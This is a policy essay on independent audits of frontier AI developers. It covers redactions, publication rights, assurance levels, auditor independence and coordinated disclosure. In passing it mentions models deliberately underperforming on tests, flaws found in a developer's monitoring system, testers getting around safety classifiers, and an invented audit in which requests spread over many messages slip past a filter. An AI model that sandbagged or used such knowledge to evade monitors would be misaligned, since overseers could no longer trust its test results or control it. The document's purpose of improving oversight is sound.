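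The agreement also has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish anything based on its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent misunderstandings from being published, but it could also keep out remarks that an employee would make to a visitor but the company would never formally attest to. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

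### What a redaction statement gives the reader

Announcing redactions helps even readers who cannot see the missing evidence, partly because it lets them draw conclusions when no redaction is announced. If an evaluator has promised to announce every redaction, readers can take a report without an announcement as complete, at least with respect to what the evaluator saw and wanted to publish. Readers could infer little from the absence of an announcement in the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not announce redactions, or in the spring report, where METR called its decisions about when to do so a "subjective judgment call". An evaluator can avoid both problems by committing in advance to mention every redaction, however minor.

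It also helps if the statement is specific. Sato's list for METR's GPT-5 report also included details and wording of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. Even if none of this affected METR's conclusions, it may have mattered to a reader with a different question. For example, someone who wanted to know how METR and OpenAI had worked together would probably have found the context about the interim report more useful than much of what METR published. If Sato had said only that the redactions were immaterial, that reader would not have known what to ask for.

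A statement that the developer removed important evidence about a danger can also put some pressure on the company, because a board member or a large customer may ask why. The pressure increases if the evaluator can say that it thinks the removal was unjustified, as METR now can at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot judge whether a table of figures is a trade secret, but an evaluator who has read it can form a view. However, the evaluator must be willing to object publicly to a company whose cooperation it needs.

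Redaction statements help readers tell which conclusions they can check and which they should treat as the evaluator's opinion, even when the missing evidence supports more than one interpretation, as in November. Decision-makers can then put more weight on the conclusions they can check and ask a second evaluator to examine the others.

Evaluators should also report on redactions in the developer's own documents as a standard part of their job. METR did so in 2025 for Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage risk, after seeing both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and again in its March review of the company's sabotage report.

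### Whether other developers and evaluators learn from the reports

Cotra expects companies to benefit from each other's published evidence. She says that they find it very hard to share detailed information privately, for social and legal reasons, and that people who have tried to arrange such sharing have struggled. Companies therefore learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Company researchers have told her that they read competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how others handle practical problems such as monitoring. These documents usually lack the detail the researchers would need to reproduce a method and test it on their own systems.

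Her evidence for this comes from her own conversations. It gives good reason to believe that developers would read more detailed reports, but it does not show that any developer has improved a safeguard because of an audit at another company. Whether publication affects developers' willingness to take part is a separate question.

Some details that would help other developers are dangerous to publish, especially those about weaknesses in monitoring. But describing the general kind of weakness is often safe and still useful. Any developer that read about the flaw METR found at Anthropic in March could check its own monitoring settings without knowing exactly how METR found it.

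UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarizes the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* as a case for maximum transparency combined with selective disclosure. Evaluators should state clearly what a test is for and how they ran it, but withhold sensitive test material on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as insights into how to get past a model's safeguards. The Canadian institute also wants them to explain which kind of user the test is meant to represent, since a result for a typical user may not apply to a malicious one.

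Besides misuse, the other reason to hold material back is contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that it scores well without having the ability being tested. Publishing all the questions would also make it easier to train models to game the tests, which is one of the problems Cotra wants outsiders to be able to detect. A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the results and a few examples, and let other evaluators see the remaining questions in confidence.

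Cotra accepts that transparency will be incomplete, because evaluators have limited time and must work around redactions. She cites METR's Hugging Face report, which included an appendix on methodology but not the investigators' prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as she can. That seems fair for the behaviour the report describes, but less so for behaviour the investigators may have missed. AI agents did much of the analysis, and without the prompts, another team cannot repeat the search or work out what those agents were likely to overlook.

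Other evaluators can still learn a good deal about how to run an investigation. In July, about a month before that report came out, METR published a guide to investigating AI behaviour after an incident. It covers which questions to answer, what access investigators might need and how to share the findings.

Published evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which may be the strongest part of Cotra's case. If evaluators publish only a high-level judgement, a careful team and a careless one can both write that the risk is low, and hardly anyone outside the company could tell them apart. A norm of explaining evidence and methods would expose weak work and make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. This matters more as the field grows. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several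 other organisations, including Hugging Face. Of OpenAI's four assessors, METR and Apollo have records in this kind of work that outsiders can examine. Another, Goodfire, will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

### The objection that only specialists read such reports

Few people will read an appendix on how an evaluator measured a trend in test scores, so critics could reasonably say that evaluators should spend their time writing a clear verdict for everyone else instead.

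But people who never open a report often rely on someone who has. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face incident. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter article, presents METR's spring report as an example of what Congress should require. A senator needs to know that someone independent of both OpenAI and METR could dispute the number of agents involved in an incident if it were wrong, but does not need to check the number personally.

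In one of the first responses to the November report, for example, thezvi compared METR's estimate with earlier ones and reported that many readers now expected faster progress, and that he had changed his own views only slightly. Others could then dispute his interpretation as well as METR's.

However, he was already following the subject closely and worried about it. Cotra hopes for scientists from a different background, who would suffer as much as anyone from a loss of control but gain much less than company employees from faster development. She expects they would balance safety and speed very differently. Publishing the evidence lets them join in, but they may also need funding, time and some reason to think developers will listen.

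## The case for a public verdict on confidential evidence

Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other experts to reach their own conclusions. Miles Brundage and colleagues think much of that evidence should remain confidential, so they want trusted auditors to examine it and publish conclusions outsiders can rely on. Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that wants to make such audits universal. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and an insurance company that specialises in AI, all of which have a stake in how auditing develops.

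### What an auditor can settle for everyone else

Publishing some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors. Even if developers published all their evidence, most readers could not tell whether a test measured what its designers intended.

Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, and they may publish less about their safeguards as criminals and governments try to break them. Models may also learn to deliberately perform badly on tests, and outsiders who see only the answers would struggle to notice.

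Companies in other industries already show confidential records to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. Shareholders can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the company's invoices. Brundage and colleagues treat a system card as the AI equivalent of a financial statement: the developer prepares it, and an auditor checks both the claims and the internal controls behind them. The auditor would also judge the developer against outside standards, because otherwise a company could pass easily by claiming very little.

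The comparison works better for questions that an auditor can settle from records, such as whether staff followed the release procedure. Readers then need to trust only that the auditor was honest and thorough. Cotra's objection is much stronger against a verdict on the overall risk, which also requires scientific judgement.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that an auditor can state how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Auditors mostly look for mistakes and negligence at the lower levels, and also try to rule out deliberate deception at the higher ones. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

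| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written-out reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems |
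| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; unredacted safety arguments; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; breaches of policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
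| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The levels also differ in how much of the company an auditor's conclusions can cover. A developer's best-known product may be well protected while an internal tool with broader permissions is not. The developer's public service may be secure while thieves could reach the model's weights by another route. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about the whole company drawn from one part of it. An AAL-1 auditor can rule out only a few such errors.

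They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the first audits at that level. At the time, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and the rest rarely had more than a few weeks. Evaluators also had to take much of what developers told them on trust.

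Access has improved since then. METR's November assessment of Anthropic looks more like AAL-2 in its length and access, but it covered only the pace of research. A full AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own safety tests, confirm that customers receive the audited model, and compare records of decisions with written policy.

METR's newer employee-level access still falls short of AAL-3, because an AAL-3 auditor would need full access to every model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, with exceptions that include details of model architecture.

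Even AAL-2 depends on employees who feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. If staff are afraid, an auditor will learn less from interviews, whatever the contract allows.

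### Why the two highest levels are out of reach

An AAL-3 auditor must be confident that the developer has left out nothing important. This is very hard to establish, because a small action can have large consequences. For example, someone could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could partly address this by offering rewards to whistleblowers and by tracking how the developer used its computing power, since a large hidden training run would leave some of it unaccounted for.

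Publishing audit evidence also raises a dilemma familiar from arms control, where the information that would reassure one side is often what the other most needs to protect. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing anything else, but they are still too slow for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out a system that hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer, but only with small models not in commercial use.

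Finally, the auditor would have to keep checking, because a developer can change its systems at any time. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They want AAL-4 to be good enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

More access does not solve every problem. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, a co-author, told NPR that results become less reliable as an evaluation expands from a model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents. Higher levels require this expansion. An AAL-3 auditor would be much harder to deceive than an AAL-1 auditor but might not be much better at predicting what a model will do next year.

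### What the public would read

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to describe the audit's scope, including anything left out and why, and to state the assurance level. The report would then give the auditor's conclusions, with the reasoning behind each one, followed by recommendations. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

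The board and some regulators could receive the full report, while other employees and government bodies receive a lightly redacted version. The developer could publish a summary for everyone else, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar arrangement, in which METR approved a summary that Anthropic had been able to edit. Requiring the auditor's approval prevents the developer from publishing a plainly misleading summary, but a fair summary can still omit a detail that some readers need.

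If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions from the refusal, as financial auditors do. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate, and they couldn't earn a good verdict by hiding bad evidence.

In the following invented example, an auditor has tested the filter meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The first version is the full report of an AAL-2 audit.

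> Model version 4.2 helped with 31 of 400 prohibited hacking requests when we spread each one over six or more messages. The filter reads only the last four messages. The safety team reported this on 3 June, and the head of product released the model two days later without the approval that company policy requires. The company's monitoring caught 12 of our 31 successful attempts. We consider the risk moderate. The company should make the filter read whole conversations before it gives the model new tools.

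A public report at AAL-1 could put the same finding like this:

> We tested version 4.2 for three weeks through its API. Its filter stopped most prohibited hacking requests but worked less well in long conversations. We consider the risk moderate, assuming that the company's monitoring catches such misuse, as the company says it does. We did not test the monitoring or examine the decision to release the model. The company should strengthen the filter. Our conclusion applies only to version 4.2 with its June settings.

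At AAL-2, the public could read:

> Over four months, we examined version 4.2 and the decision to release it, and confirmed that customers receive the version we tested. The model's filter worked less well in long conversations. The company knew this and released the model without following its own approval policy. The company's monitoring missed most of our successful attempts. We consider the risk moderate. The company should strengthen the filter before it gives the model new tools. Our conclusion no longer holds if the company changes the model, the filter, the monitoring or the tools.

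Neither public version reveals how many messages an attacker would need. Readers of the AAL-1 version learn about the weakness but have to trust the company about the monitoring, which in this case would be a mistake. Readers of the AAL-2 version learn that the company broke its own rules but cannot tell why the auditor considers the risk moderate rather than serious.

The developer might also insist that its approval process is confidential. If it could remove that sentence, the public would learn much less from four months of work. The assurance level describes only how deeply the auditor looked, so readers would still need a redaction statement to know that something was removed.

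### When a verdict expires

The last sentence of each public version reflects Brundage and colleagues' view that a conclusion should lapse when its assumptions fail. The auditor would define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the auditor would downgrade or flag the conclusion until someone had reviewed it. A simpler option is to give each conclusion an expiry date.

Different conclusions would need checking at different intervals. A review once or twice a year might be enough for a company's safety culture. A new model or a serious incident should lead to a separate review. Software would have to monitor public systems continuously for changes in behavior.

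METR's November verdict of low catastrophic risk applied to Anthropic's models as they had been almost four months earlier. METR stated the date clearly, but a public register showing whether the conclusion still applied would have helped anyone who read about the verdict in the news.

The rule is easiest to enforce where auditors already have good access. An AAL-1 auditor may not notice that a developer has changed a filter, so the developer would have to report the change. Experts also disagree about how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. Until they settle this, fixed expiry dates seem safer for AAL-1 audits, even though some verdicts would expire while still correct.

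### Standards for the audit and for the developer

Financial auditors have rules for how to conduct an audit and rules for what a company's accounts should contain. AI auditors have some rules of the first kind but very few of the second.

The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and covers matters such as access and limits on publication. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold standard that would specify, for example, when a developer must share information about training. ISO 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for people who audit a company's system for managing AI, but it does not cover audits of individual AI systems, according to Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*.

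AI auditors may be able to borrow from existing professional standards. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that these standards already cover independence, evidence and how to issue an opinion. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it has an interest in this view, but it accepts that the standards are not sufficient on their own.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that most laws require developers to have a safety policy without specifying much of what should be in it. An auditor therefore cannot use these laws to determine how safe a frontier model has to be, and a verdict on compliance can be accurate but not very reassuring.

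### Who pays the auditor

An auditor also has to be able to displease a client without risking too much of its own income. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. These fees gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and the consulting meant that Andersen was partly checking work it had helped to design.

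Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep auditing separate from consulting and to charge fees that don't depend on the result. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on an audit. These rules are hard to apply because the field is small and many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI for specialised nonprofits and government institutes. As a compromise, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task on a larger audit but not lead it.

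An audit firm should not depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, the limit for a single client is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI audit firm would probably need other kinds of clients to stay below that limit.

The authors therefore want someone other than the developer to pay, and mention insurers, large business customers, a fund managed by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage thinks they could also create demand by refusing to cover companies that have not had an independent evaluation. But some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their policies, and insurers are better suited to covering the everyday risks of using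 AI than a catastrophe that nobody knows how to price.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay auditors through a common fund, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A fund would stop a developer from punishing a critical auditor by withholding fees, but the developer could still withhold access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Even METR, which accepts no fees, has this problem. To solve it, someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor and guarantee access.

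Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to pay auditors, because there is little evidence about which works best. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who would license and pay auditors among the questions for a policy conference in Washington.

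AVERI has also had to consider its own independence. Its funders include AI company employees and an AI insurer, and several developers have offered it free use of their models. Brundage disclosed this at the launch and said that no donor provides most of the money. AVERI plans only pilot audits, but readers of its research should know about these ties.

### Who audits the auditors

After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those whose work is poor. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help it hire people who understand frontier AI. Several governments could appoint board members so no single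 country controlled it.

Accreditation would start with basic knowledge of AI systems, auditing and ethics. Auditors could then qualify in specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so university researchers could help while gaining experience.

California took a small step in this direction in September, when its governor signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and created a registry of AI evaluators. A registry makes auditors easier to find, but somebody still has to check the quality of their work.

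Auditors may also need legal protection. A small nonprofit could avoid auditing the riskiest systems if it feared a developer would sue after a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues support protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible.

### The risk of false assurance

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that a market for auditors would reward speed and low cost over safety. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and if an agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that stayed strict would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were small enough to survive.

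Scholl expects the incentives in AI to be even worse in one respect. Someone who buys a building usually wants strict fire rules because their own building might burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly audited model with more features, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but it would weaken the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods.

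He was criticising a proposal from Fathom, a nonprofit that also helps fund AVERI. Under it, developers could choose to be certified by a government-licensed organisation in return for some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues do not propose this exchange. They warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

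They accept most of the history behind Scholl's argument. They cite the 2008 crisis themselves and admit that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They would respond with the safeguards described above and an explicit assurance level, so that nobody mistakes three weeks of testing for proof that a company is safe. But an assurance level only helps people who understand it, and many lay readers take even a carefully limited opinion as a guarantee.

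This is a good answer to the charge that audits can never work, but it gives less reason to rely on verdicts now. Developers can already advertise favourable audits, but AI has no equivalent of the accounting oversight board and no settled alternative to developers paying for their own audits. For now, a verdict should carry weight mainly where it concerns specific facts the auditor checked directly.

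Brundage and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether broader verdicts deserve more trust. A second team would repeat an audit with the same access, and the oversight body would measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A developer could agree to a repeat audit before any oversight body exists. METR's ambiguous, redacted evidence from November would be a hard first test.

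## The case for letting developers withhold information

Developers that give evaluators access still want to limit how much of what evaluators see is made public. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, so it has to show them far more than it would publish. Some of that material could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The right to withhold it is part of what makes the company willing to give evaluators such deep access.

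AI developers, like other technology companies, want to protect commercial information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that technology companies typically forbid the firms they work with to share confidential information without consent, and that Reuters has seen a contract that lets an AI developer impose the same restriction on an evaluator. This restriction interferes with an evaluator's work more than a supplier's, because part of an evaluator's job is to inform outsiders. An evaluator may also need the information a developer most wants to protect in order to judge a model's risk.

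### Sam McCandlish's defence of the November redactions

McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded in a statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, on the day METR published its assessment of the company's pace of research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff, thought Anthropic had made the right choice and said the company would keep assessing it.

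Developers may have a good safety reason to withhold information. If METR's report had explained how Anthropic doubled its pace, competitors could have copied the methods, and the whole industry might have sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had just argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, so publishing such methods would have undermined his plan.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) favour more disclosure, but in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* they warn that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to automate more of their own research.

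However, the same redactions could be made for safety or commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which motivated Anthropic. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could have been the largest such offering ever. One way to distinguish the two motives is to ask who else may see the evidence. A regulator or a second evaluator would not use it to build a competing model, so the roadmap argument gives Anthropic little reason to keep it from them. If they read it and agreed that publication would be dangerous, McCandlish's defence would be much more convincing.

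The argument is also stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of a new training method, but usually less from a graph of how fast one input to research had grown. The case for removing evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages depends on whether Anthropic could have published a less revealing version of that evidence.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's philosophy of a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt published safety methods and detailed risk analyses help society oversee AI. This requires Anthropic to publish a lot. It can do so while keeping its methods for building more capable models secret, although some research advances both safety and capabilities.

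### When delay, a summary or fewer readers would be enough

A developer can protect a secret without permanently withholding it. It can publish the information later, give less detail, or show the full version only to people it trusts.

Delaying publication is usually the best option for a weakness that attackers could exploit. Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, gives it a fixed period to make repairs (often 90 days), and then publishes. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix. The deadline also stops the company from leaving the flaw open indefinitely while nobody outside knows about it.

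An evaluator could adapt this by announcing at once that it had found a serious weakness and publishing the technical details when the period ended. This approach might suit some of the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring system. If an outsider confirmed OpenAI's fixes, the company would have less reason to keep all the details secret, though a full account of how the monitoring works could still help someone find another flaw.

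The usual schedule for disclosing flaws is harder to apply to AI systems. A developer can correct a monitoring setting in a day, but a trick that gets a model to give harmful answers may still work after several attempts to train the model against it, and may also work on other companies' models. The evaluator should therefore warn those companies privately before it publishes, and may have to give everyone more time to fix the flaw. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues also note that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use published information about safeguards to evade them. Some details of monitoring may therefore have to stay secret even after the developer has fixed every known flaw.

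Coordinated disclosure also requires that the evaluator be free to publish after the deadline. If the evaluator needs the developer's permission, the developer can ignore the deadline.

Delaying publication does much less to reduce the risk from dangerous biological or cyber details, because a working method for making a pathogen more harmful remains dangerous after the developer has stopped its model from explaining it. Removing such details from the public report is justified, but readers can still learn how many tasks the model completed, how experts did on the same tasks and whether the safeguards held. People with the right expertise can examine the rest in confidence. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers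 found ways around these filters, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

Methods that would help competitors are harder to deal with, but summaries can often preserve the evidence that matters for safety. The same paper suggests that developers publish normalised compute figures. For example, a graph could start at 100 and show how fast training compute had grown without revealing how much Anthropic used. Readers of the November assessment could then have checked METR's view that compute did not cause the acceleration, though they would still have had to trust Anthropic's underlying figures.

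Delaying publication would also help, because rivals may discover a method on their own or move on to a better one. The paper suggests first telling auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to the developer's public ones, then telling everyone else after a short delay. If a developer cannot safely summarise certain compute figures, the paper recommends disclosing them under a non-disclosure agreement or in a private report to a regulator.

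There are strong reasons to protect customer data, but a public report seldom needs to include it. An evaluator reporting how often a model helped with fraud can publish the number of cases and a description that does not identify anyone. Researchers who work with sensitive health records already use secure environments where staff screen results before releasing them. A developer could offer evaluators the same arrangement. Without any access to customers' conversations, evaluators would find it very hard to check how well the developer detects misuse.

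Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. The company can lose this protection by showing those communications to outsiders, so it has a good reason to withhold them even from an evaluator. But privilege generally does not cover the underlying facts. An engineer who tells a lawyer that a safeguard failed can still tell the evaluator that it failed. A developer that sends every internal investigation through its lawyers may end up with few documents it is willing to share. In that case, it should give the evaluator a factual account based on ordinary records, and the evaluator should state that it could not see the investigation.

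Some secrets belong to third parties, such as a chip supplier, a business partner or another AI developer. The developer may have no right to reveal them, but it can ask for permission, omit the third party's name or describe only how the information affects the risk. If the third party refuses permission, the evaluator can say that somebody other than the developer blocked the disclosure. Otherwise, readers would tend to blame the developer or suspect it of using a supplier's contract as an excuse.

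### Two kinds of redaction right

Many contracts so far have let the developer remove any non-public information. That covers nearly everything evaluators discover, because they come in to see things that are not public. The developer can remove a trade secret, an embarrassing email or the number of times a safeguard failed, without explaining why.

If a contract lists the categories of information a developer may withhold, the developer has to show that a passage belongs to one of them, such as customer data or legal advice. An evaluator can usually tell whether it does. The developer may object that nobody can list every secret in advance, and that a forgotten category could harm the company. The contract could address this by letting the developer request an exception, with a neutral expert deciding whether to grant it.

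In his September proposal, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he said Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable.

A ban on redacting findings to protect a company's reputation is a good principle, but it is hard to enforce on its own because outsiders cannot see a company's motives. The most unfavourable findings are also often sensitive. If an evaluator learned that Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the attacks in a test, the company could honestly say that this information would interest attackers. The ban works better with a list of categories that may be redacted, since the list limits what the developer can remove and the ban deals with abuse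 of the list.

Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, after Amodei's promise, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until those evaluators had learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

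A week later, the company announced its three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Needs no permission; can publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest | Employee-like, with company hardware and office space | Similar to the middle level; Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices |

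Six METR researchers work at the highest level, and SecureBio is at the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some caution about that subject is reasonable, but SecureBio needs permission to publish any part of its review, even criticism of Anthropic's reasoning that wouldn't help an attacker. With a narrow redaction right, Anthropic could remove the dangerous details and let SecureBio publish everything else. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

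News reports differ on what the limits at the highest level mean. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News reports that Anthropic may remove these categories from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR can challenge a redaction of something it has read, but can say little about a document it has never seen. Anthropic should state separately what METR cannot see and what METR can see but not publish.

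OpenAI told Reuters in October that it was not seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information but let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Later that month, METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring pilot under terms that did not let them disclose redactions. OpenAI may have agreed to those terms before it adopted its current practice, but future evaluators would be wise to get that practice in writing.

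For the spring report on four developers, METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which of its non-public evidence could appear in public. Under this arrangement, evidence stays secret until someone at the company agrees to release it, even if nobody has decided to withhold it. If evaluators could publish everything the developer had not challenged by a deadline, a slow or overcautious legal department would no longer keep information secret by default.

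### The fear that evaluators will leak

Developers also worry that an evaluator who spends months inside a company may learn how its engineers solve a problem and later use that knowledge at a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that embedded evaluators can learn confidential information by accident, from an overheard conversation or a screen they were not supposed to see. Redacting the public report does not reduce this risk, because the evaluator already knows the information.

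Developers can guard more directly against evaluators leaking confidential information. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting evaluators to the systems they need, seating them away from unrelated work and checking their notes before they leave the building. They also propose a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Similarly, some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

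Under strong restrictions of this kind, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move straight to a rival. But the restrictions have drawbacks. An employee who might report a problem in private is less likely to do so with a colleague watching. A rule against working at two companies would leave some developers without an experienced team, because there are so few qualified evaluators, or prevent evaluators from noticing that two companies had made the same mistake. It would be better to apply such a rule to individuals than to whole organisations.

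To protect secrets, METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, ranging from public information to material that only a small internal group may see. It gives every non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff avoid naming the developer even when both people in a conversation know who it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries on the screen outside a meeting room, or bets on public prediction markets about subjects they have inside knowledge of.

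These rules also bar METR staff from commenting publicly on developers based on non-public information, so a researcher who knows from such information that a company's claim is misleading cannot correct it on social media. METR's official reports therefore matter even more, because its staff have few other ways to tell the public what they know.

Evaluators can also be hacked. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole an API key (a credential for using AI models over the internet) for public models. After investigating with its security consultants, METR concluded that the attackers had probably not reached any sensitive information in either incident.

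The incidents show that attackers already target evaluators, and they will have more reason to as evaluators learn more. This is a reason to keep the most sensitive work on the developer's premises and equipment. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who broke into a remote evaluator with very deep access might be able to steal a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Working on site reduces this risk without removing anything from the public report.

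### Courts and safe harbours

A non-disclosure agreement does not override a court order. If someone sues a developer after an accident, they may ask the court for the full audit report, including weaknesses the company knew about but had not fixed. The evaluator's interview notes and drafts could be relevant too. Capital One's experience with its consultant's report shows this concern is realistic.

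Charnock and colleagues recommend that the contract require an evaluator to tell the developer about any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The court can then give the report to the parties without making it public. The developer might also want its lawyers to hold the evaluator's notes. This could protect genuine secrets, but the evaluator would need guaranteed access to the notes to defend its conclusions.

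The legal risk is somewhat unfair while audits remain voluntary. A developer that invites evaluators creates a written record of its failings, but a more careless competitor can avoid one by refusing. However, Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this, since an audit that could never reveal wrongdoing would not reassure anyone. A developer can improve its legal position by fixing what the report criticises and documenting the fixes.

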